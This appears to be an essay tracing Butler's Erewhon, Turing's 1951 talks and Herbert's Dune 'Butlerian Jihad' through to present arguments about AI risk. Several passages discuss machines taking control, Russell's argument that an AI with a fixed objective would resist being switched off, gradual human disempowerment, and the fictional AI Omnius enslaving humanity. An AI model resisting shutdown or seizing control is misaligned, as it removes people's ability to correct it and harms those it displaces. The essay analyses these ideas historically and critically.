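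Turing finally named Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and considered the consequences of building them. He thought intellectuals would oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people would have "to expect the machines to take control", as *Erewhon* describes.

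The points about death and conversation give some reason to expect machines to become cleverer than people. A machine that never dies need not lose what it has learned, and it can pass its knowledge on to others. But Turing gave no argument that greater intelligence would lead to control, and simply referred to Butler. The treatise's author reaches the same conclusion by arguing from competition and dependence, which hardly requires the machines to be intelligent.

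Machines never take control in *Erewhon* because the Erewhonians destroy them first. Turing took the professor's forecast from the novel but left out the reply to it, the civil war and the ban on machines.

In another BBC talk, on 15 May 1951, Turing was less sure about control. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the human species would still feel greatly humbled. He compared the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, but said it was much closer. He thought it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, if it came at all, whereas the Erewhonians who saw nothing to fear had counted on at least ten thousand years.

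Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. The philosopher Jack Copeland called the closing predictions "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people who panic about machines, but was also partly serious. Gonçalves thinks Turing was satirising intellectuals who protected their own status, and sincerely hoped that intelligent machines would spread power more widely.

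Gonçalves's reading explains why Turing spends so much of the talk on intellectuals, whom he had also teased in 1948 and 1950. It explains less well why he told his listeners in May that the danger "can give us anxiety". He could have been joking about the intellectuals and serious about the machines. Either way, his practical conclusion differed from that of the treatise's author, since he ended the 1950 paper by suggesting where to begin building machines that could compete with people.

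### Later admirers

Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, returned to Butler's 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. According to the artist Joost Rekveld, Mumford thought readers should discount only the letter's closing call to destroy every machine. It is hard to discount only that call, because the passage on the machines' future virtues is just as comic. Butler borrows from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech to list the miseries that the machines will escape, among them "the insolence of office".

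The historian of technology George Dyson took the letter's title for his book *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), which traces the idea of machine intelligence from the seventeenth century to the internet. Dyson was interested in Butler's suggestion that evolution could continue in machines, and thought that intelligence was emerging in computer networks. He did not adopt Butler's call for war on machines, and wrote that he suspected nature was "on the side of the machines". The book also brought the letter new readers. One blogger, who had known the letter mainly through Dyson's quotations, posted the full text on the technology blog Rough Type and found it highly relevant amid new predictions of servitude to AI.

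Some of Butler's keenest readers did not want to stop the machines. The Extropians were technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and the other limits of the human body. Fineman (1999) posted the chapters to their mailing list as *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*. In June 2001 a subscriber described the novel as about a land that had banned progress for fear of "machine descendants of humans". Max More (2001), a founder of the movement, answered in *Re: Erewhon by Samuel Butler* by recommending Dyson's discussion of Butler's "far-sighted views". Extropians could like the treatise's forecast without sharing its horror. Their own hopes were closer to the reply to the treatise, in which people develop by adding machines to themselves.

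Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, described both sides of the Erewhonian debate in *Human Compatible* (2019) and found it strikingly similar to the present one. He thought Butler was ambivalent, because the narrator scolds the Erewhonians for giving up machinery but shows them living contentedly without it. However, the scolding was almost certainly added in the 1901 edition.

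Recent popular accounts are less careful. In January 2025 the letter circulated on social media after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it. Slashdot's summary of the story, *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, says that Butler "later came to publicly embrace his position". He acknowledged writing the letter, but he never said in public that he expected machines to supplant people. The summary also says that the Erewhonians destroyed three hundred years of inventions, but the figure in the novel is 271 years.

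Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* compares Butler with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risk of human extinction from AI. It says that Butler's 1863 letter predicted "hostile creatures", but the text printed underneath predicts kindly ones. *The Book of Machines*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, is more useful because it reprints long passages from the novel, so readers can judge for themselves.

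### One author, two Erewhonians

Taylor and Dorin sort the themes of early writing about evolving machines into three classes:

- **Takeover by intelligent machines.** Machines displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers in the survey thought that the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable.
- **Effects on human evolution.** People might degenerate because machines do everything for them, or grow more capable by joining machines to their bodies.
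- **Effects on human society.** People might become the machines' servants, or have to find something to do once machines meet all their needs.

These classes overlap, and Butler appears in all of them. The scheme shows that fear of a takeover was only one of several responses to the idea, and that Butler had explored most of them by 1872. It is less useful as an account of what he believed.

Taylor and Dorin write that in *Erewhon* Butler was concerned that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that natural selection would no longer keep human bodies strong. In the novel, this fear belongs to a writer who defends machines against the treatise, and the wording is the narrator's summary of his view. Taylor and Dorin also attribute to Butler the treatise's complaint that machines have preyed on people's preference for material over spiritual interests. Their account makes Butler seem to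 share the fears of two opponents and to have turned against machines after his hopeful article of 1865.

Butler arguably invented both fears, and he may have felt some of each. But the novel alone cannot show that he had changed his mind.

### Two present arguments about AI

Russell's argument for concern about AI starts from goals. If people give a capable machine a fixed objective, it will have a reason to stop them switching it off, even without any natural wish to live, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. If the objective differs from what people really want, they may no longer be able to correct the machine.

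The engines in the treatise have needs, but its author never explains what a machine would try to do with its power. He distrusts the moral sense of machines without asking how they would acquire one, or whether their makers could influence it. Turing said more about this in 1950, when he described training a machine with reward and punishment signals and warned that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

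In the treatise, people design the machines. Taylor and Dorin find machines that design their own successors in later fiction, such as S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), where this speeds up the machines' evolution. The treatise's author has no comparable reason to expect progress to accelerate beyond human control.

The treatise is much closer to Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over more of these roles. Firms and states that keep people in important roles for their own sake may lose out to rivals that do not.

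The treatise has the same combination of competition, convenience and slow change. The Erewhonians content with this future say that bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and that the desires of people and machines will never conflict enough to cause a fight. The treatise's author objects to the outcome but does not dispute how it would come about.

The two arguments differ over whether people will remain useful. The contented Erewhonians see no reason to worry about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". They assume that machines will always need human servants. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that need disappears. Butler had noticed this difficulty in 1863, when he acknowledged that machines might eventually reproduce without human help.

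The treatise's author could have used this point against his contented opponents. If the machines would be kind only because they needed servants, they might stop being kind once they no longer needed them. This would have been a better answer than his appeal to horror, though it would have required him to revise his picture of the future, in which people become the machines' domestic animals but still have work to do.

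He also demands a ban in one country without considering what would happen if another country kept its machines. By his own reasoning, a nation that gave up improvements would fall behind one that did not. The same problem arises for present-day proposals to halt AI development.

### Whether Butler was a prophet

Butler's own testimony is the best evidence against calling him a prophet of AI risk. He told Darwin that he had first developed the idea "without a particle of serious meaning". He also argued both sides of the question, which made it likely that some later reader would think him far-sighted. Admirers who remember his warning about machine successors have also forgotten that these were supposed to be gentle and free from sin.

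One can answer that an argument may be good even if its author was joking. To make an absurd conclusion plausible, Butler needed premises his readers would accept, and some of those premises, such as the pressure of competition, were true. The conclusion may have seemed absurd in 1872 mainly because machines could do so little.

This is a good reason to take the treatise seriously, but Butler was not a prophet, since he did not expect the prediction to come true. Turing is better described as one. In 1950 he forecast that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

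## Dune and the naming of the Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after a revolt against machines much like the one in *Erewhon*. Herbert (1920–1986), an American journalist and science-fiction writer, called this revolt the Butlerian Jihad. He probably named it after Samuel Butler, as is usually said, but the evidence is thinner than most people who repeat this seem to realise.

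### The revolt in Herbert's novels

Herbert never describes the revolt directly. In the glossary to *Dune*, he defines it as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G., a span of ninety-three years. B.G. means before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which later controls all travel between the stars. The revolt's chief commandment survives in the scripture of Herbert's future, the Orange Catholic Bible: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

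In the opening scene, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit explains the revolt to the fifteen-year-old hero, Paul Atreides, whom she has come to test. The Bene Gesserit are an order of women who train their minds and bodies and secretly steer politics. The Reverend Mother tells Paul that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only permitted "other men with machines to enslave them". In her account the masters were human. She is not a neutral source, since her order is one of the schools that grew up after the revolt to train human abilities.

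Other schools trained Mentats, who replace the forbidden computers by memorizing vast amounts of data and calculating probabilities from it. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981), which draws on interviews with the novelist, traces the idea to Herbert's grandmother. She came from the Kentucky hills, could not read, and entertained the children with her gift for arithmetic. One Mentat in *Dune* tells his employer, a baron with no such training, that even the baron could outperform the old machines. That may be flattery, but it suggests that Herbert did not imagine the lost computers as superhuman.

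In *Dune notes*, the essayist Gwern collects passages about the Jihad from Herbert's later novels and argues that it was not a war of survival against murderous robots. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, says that its target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says people had let machines take over their sense of beauty and judgments they should have made themselves. In an earlier book, Leto relives a sermon from the time of the revolt in which the preacher insists that humans must set their own guidelines. Gwern points out that this would be an odd way to rally people whom the machines were trying to exterminate.

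Gwern also stresses that Leto's aunt Alia, who has ancestral memories too, wishes for a machine adviser because one could "never distrust a machine". Gwern thinks that nobody who remembered a robot tyranny could believe this. This is weaker evidence than the sermon, since people often long for things they have good reason to fear. Herbert's machines were also more than tools. He lists conscious robots among the Jihad's targets and writes elsewhere that an artificial intelligence once "guided" people. But a machine can have a mind and considerable influence without trying to kill anyone. Herbert did imagine machines hunting down the last human beings, but in a possible future that Leto is trying to prevent, not in the history of the Jihad.

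Herbert expressed a similar view outside the novels. In 1968 he published an article in the *San Francisco Examiner* that looked back from the year 2068 on a bloody revolt against computer control. In the passage O'Reilly quotes, people revolted because stored data "had been used to harass and persecute" those whose views differed from the majority's. In *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a guide to home computers, Herbert dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would one day win out over human intelligence. He wrote that it made good drama, "but it ain't gonna happen", and blamed how people used their tools and what they believed about them. Butler had called the takeover of mankind by machines "obviously absurd" in 1872, so neither man expected the takeover that people now cite them as predicting.

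### Samuel Butler or Frank Butler

The argument that the Butlerian Jihad is named after Samuel Butler rests on two resemblances. *Erewhon* and *Dune* both describe a society that destroyed its machines long ago and still forbids them, and the revolt in *Dune* bears Butler's surname. Sci Phi Journal states the allusion as a fact, and bedwards, in *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad*, says that Butler "inspired it all". Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* says only that the name could easily be an allusion. In the Extropian mailing list's 2001 discussion of *Erewhon*, Damien Broderick connected the two books, and Greg Burch admitted he had missed the allusion when reading *Dune*.

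No statement by Herbert about the name seems to have surfaced. O'Reilly's index lists many pages for the Butlerian Jihad and has entries for Huxley, Orwell and Asimov, but none for Samuel Butler or *Erewhon*. He suggests that the revolt may have come from the fear of computers in Herbert's time, which could well be right but doesn't explain the name.

Herbert took names from other writers' work in his other books and left readers to notice them, which gives the allusion some support. He called the hero of *The Santaroga Barrier* (1968) Dasein, a central term in Martin Heidegger's philosophy. O'Reilly credits a reader who wrote to Herbert with first noticing the references to Heidegger.

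A rival account traces the name to Frank Butler, a lawyer from Stanwood, Washington. As a student he had helped to organise opposition to the R. H. Thomson Expressway, a road that would have cut through part of Seattle's Arboretum. The blogger rainier96 (2014) writes in *Rage against the machine* that Herbert borrowed the surname of this friend, who had helped to set off a popular revolt. The blogger cautions that the only support for the story was a Wikipedia citation of an article in the Everett *Herald* from 2000. That article appeared thirty-five years after Herbert published *Dune*.

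The two men did meet. Crosscut's *Concrete dragons*, which reports a talk Butler gave after he retired, says that he was in his last year at the University of Washington in 1969. He persuaded his fellow students to bring in two organisers who worked with the Chicago activist Saul Alinsky for a weekend of training in spring 1970. Herbert was there as a reporter for the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Butler remembers him trying to get every student he met to buy *Dune*.

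The name cannot have come from a friendship that began that weekend, because the term is already in the 1965 edition of *Dune*. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, cites that edition by page and takes the Jihad and its dates from the first novel alone. Herbert used the name again in *Dune Messiah* (1969), also before the training. *Analog* began serialising the first part of the story in December 1963, according to Oregon Encyclopedia's *Franklin Patrick Herbert Jr. (1920–1986)*. If the name was already in the serial, Herbert was using it even longer before the friendship began.

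Could Herbert and Frank Butler have met earlier in the campaign? Cascade PBS's *Slaying concrete dragons* traces the road to 1960, when voters approved money for street improvements, and describes local opposition that grew only gradually into a citywide movement. But University of Washington Libraries' *Seattle Freeway Revolt Activists collection* dates the organised revolt from 1968, with its most intense years lasting until 1972, when voters rejected the expressway. Butler was probably still at school when Herbert finished the first part of *Dune* in 1963.

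Crosscut does not mention the Jihad. The story may have started when Herbert met a young man called Butler who was fighting bulldozers and joked that he had named a revolt after him, but this is only a guess. The claim that the Jihad was named after Frank Butler is almost certainly wrong. That doesn't prove it was named after Samuel Butler, because the surname is common, but the surname and the plot together make him by far the most likely source.

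### Jehanne Butler and Serena Butler

Herbert's novels never identify a Butler who gave the revolt its name. Two later works invented one.

*The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion to the novels edited by Willis McNelly, makes Jehanne Butler the leader of the revolt. In the extracts that Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) reprints, the movement loses its larger aims once she is gone. It then has "no higher objective than the destruction of the computers", and it dwindles as it runs out of targets, leaving behind poverty, opportunity and a deep fear of thinking machines. According to another entry, the Bene Gesserit sponsored the campaign, which rid them of a rival for control of the future.

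It is unclear how much of this was Herbert's idea. DiTommaso considers the encyclopedia more a fan's guide than a research tool. But McNelly, in a recollection that Gwern quotes, said he and Herbert had planned to write a novel together about the Jihad, broadly following the encyclopedia's story, and that Herbert had agreed to his outline before dying. McNelly had no written notes from Herbert to confirm this.

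The novel that did appear was *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, the first of three prequels. Its heroine, Serena Butler, lives on one of the last free planets and hopes to overthrow the machines. In the trilogy's history, people had grown complacent and left everything to machines. Ambitious humans called the Titans used this dependence to seize power. They ruled for a century, until they gave too much control to an artificial intelligence named Omnius, which overthrew them and enslaved nearly all of humanity for nine hundred years.

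The Titans fit what the Reverend Mother told Paul, since they are people who use machines to enslave other people. Omnius turns the story into the war against robot rulers that Gwern says Frank Herbert never wrote. The publisher's description, reproduced by the book site Margins, says the authors worked from Frank Herbert's notes. Brian Herbert reported finding notes for a seventh *Dune* novel, but that does not show that Omnius came from his father, and the passages about the Jihad in the original books suggest it did not.

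In the same description, Omnius has lost patience with disobedient humans and decided that it no longer needs them. The contented Erewhonians had assumed that machines would always need people. The prequels show what might happen if machines did not, and in this respect they are closer to the argument in *Erewhon* than Herbert's own novels are.

### The two bans

The Erewhonians and the rebels in Herbert's novels both destroyed machines, but they had different reasons and wrote different rules.

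| | *Erewhon* | Herbert's *Dune* novels |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A forecast that machines would surpass people | People with machines had enslaved others, who had given up thinking for themselves |
| What the ban covers | Everything invented in the previous 271 years, and all new inventions | Machines that imitate the human mind |
| What replaced the machines | Older and simpler tools | Mentats and other specially trained people |
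| How people keep the ban | By law, after destroying workshops and books on mechanics | By a religious commandment and lasting disgust |

The Erewhonians acted on a prediction, before any machine had harmed them. The rebels in *Dune* had already lost their freedom, so they needed no theory of machine evolution to see that something was wrong. The professor would have said that waiting for such proof is dangerous, because by then people may be too dependent on machines to revolt. Herbert's rebels succeeded, but it took them almost a century.

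The rule in *Dune* suits its purpose better because it bans only machines that resemble a human mind. It would allow a steam engine or a mangle, and Herbert's characters keep spaceships and energy shields. But it is harder to apply than the Erewhonians' cut-off date, because somebody has to decide when a machine resembles a mind. DiTommaso mentions an index of acceptable machines, which suggests that the commandment was not enough by itself. In the opening scene, the Reverend Mother says that the scripture should instead have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind.

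The greatest difference is in what came afterwards. The professor in *Erewhon* saw no human improvement that could offset the progress of machines, but Herbert supposed that people could improve a great deal if they had to. The Reverend Mother says that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. O'Reilly sees in this a new science of the subjective, whose students trust their own trained awareness where people today would trust a thermometer or a calculator.

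That reading leaves out much of the harm that followed the Jihad. DiTommaso argues that the Jihad brought technology to a halt and helped to create a rigid feudal society, in which the amount of training people receive depends on their rank. The Spacing Guild trained its navigators so narrowly that it became a parasite on the society it served. People in *Dune* have replaced their dependence on thinking machines with a heavy dependence on a few schools and on the drug that the navigators need. They also do not entirely trust the machines' replacements. In *Dune Messiah*, the old hatred of computers still affects how a Reverend Mother feels about a Mentat.

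The taboo in *Dune* has also lasted far longer, for ten thousand years. Within three centuries the Erewhonians no longer felt strongly about their ban, although they still took away the narrator's watch. Religion has probably helped preserve the taboo in *Dune*, because later generations can obey a commandment without following the original argument. People still evade it. Aristocrats enjoy mechanical fencing partners that retain a taint of immorality, and the engineers of the planet Ix make devices that nearly or actually break the ban.

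Herbert's rebels also avoided a weakness in the Erewhonian plan, which covered only one country. They wiped out thinking machines in "most of the universe", leaving hardly any rivals who could profit by keeping them, though the Ixians were an exception.

### The phrase in arguments about AI

People now use "Butlerian Jihad" as a slogan for banning AI, though they disagree about what to ban. In his 2021 essay *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed banning AI research by treating it like the creation of human-animal hybrids, which many people find repugnant whether or not it is dangerous. Herbert's commandment similarly forbids a kind of machine without requiring proof that it does harm.

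Others use the phrase more loosely. Set Side B's *Frank Herbert's Book on Computers* recalls that the rebels destroyed all computers and robots, which it says "doesn't seem like such a bad idea!" these days. The remark introduces a guide to home computers, so it is more a sign of annoyance than a proposal to ban them. In May 2026 Driftless Area Review published its extracts from the encyclopedia under the heading "Dune's Warning About Thinking Machines" but did not call for a ban.

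People who use the slogan may also disagree about where the danger comes from. Those who worry about companies or governments using AI to control people are close to Herbert's Reverend Mother, and might be satisfied with strict limits on who may own the machines and how the owners may use them. Others expect AI itself to take control, which is closer to the prequels and to the professor in *Erewhon*. Limits on ownership would not satisfy them because, in their view, the machines would be dangerous whoever owned them.
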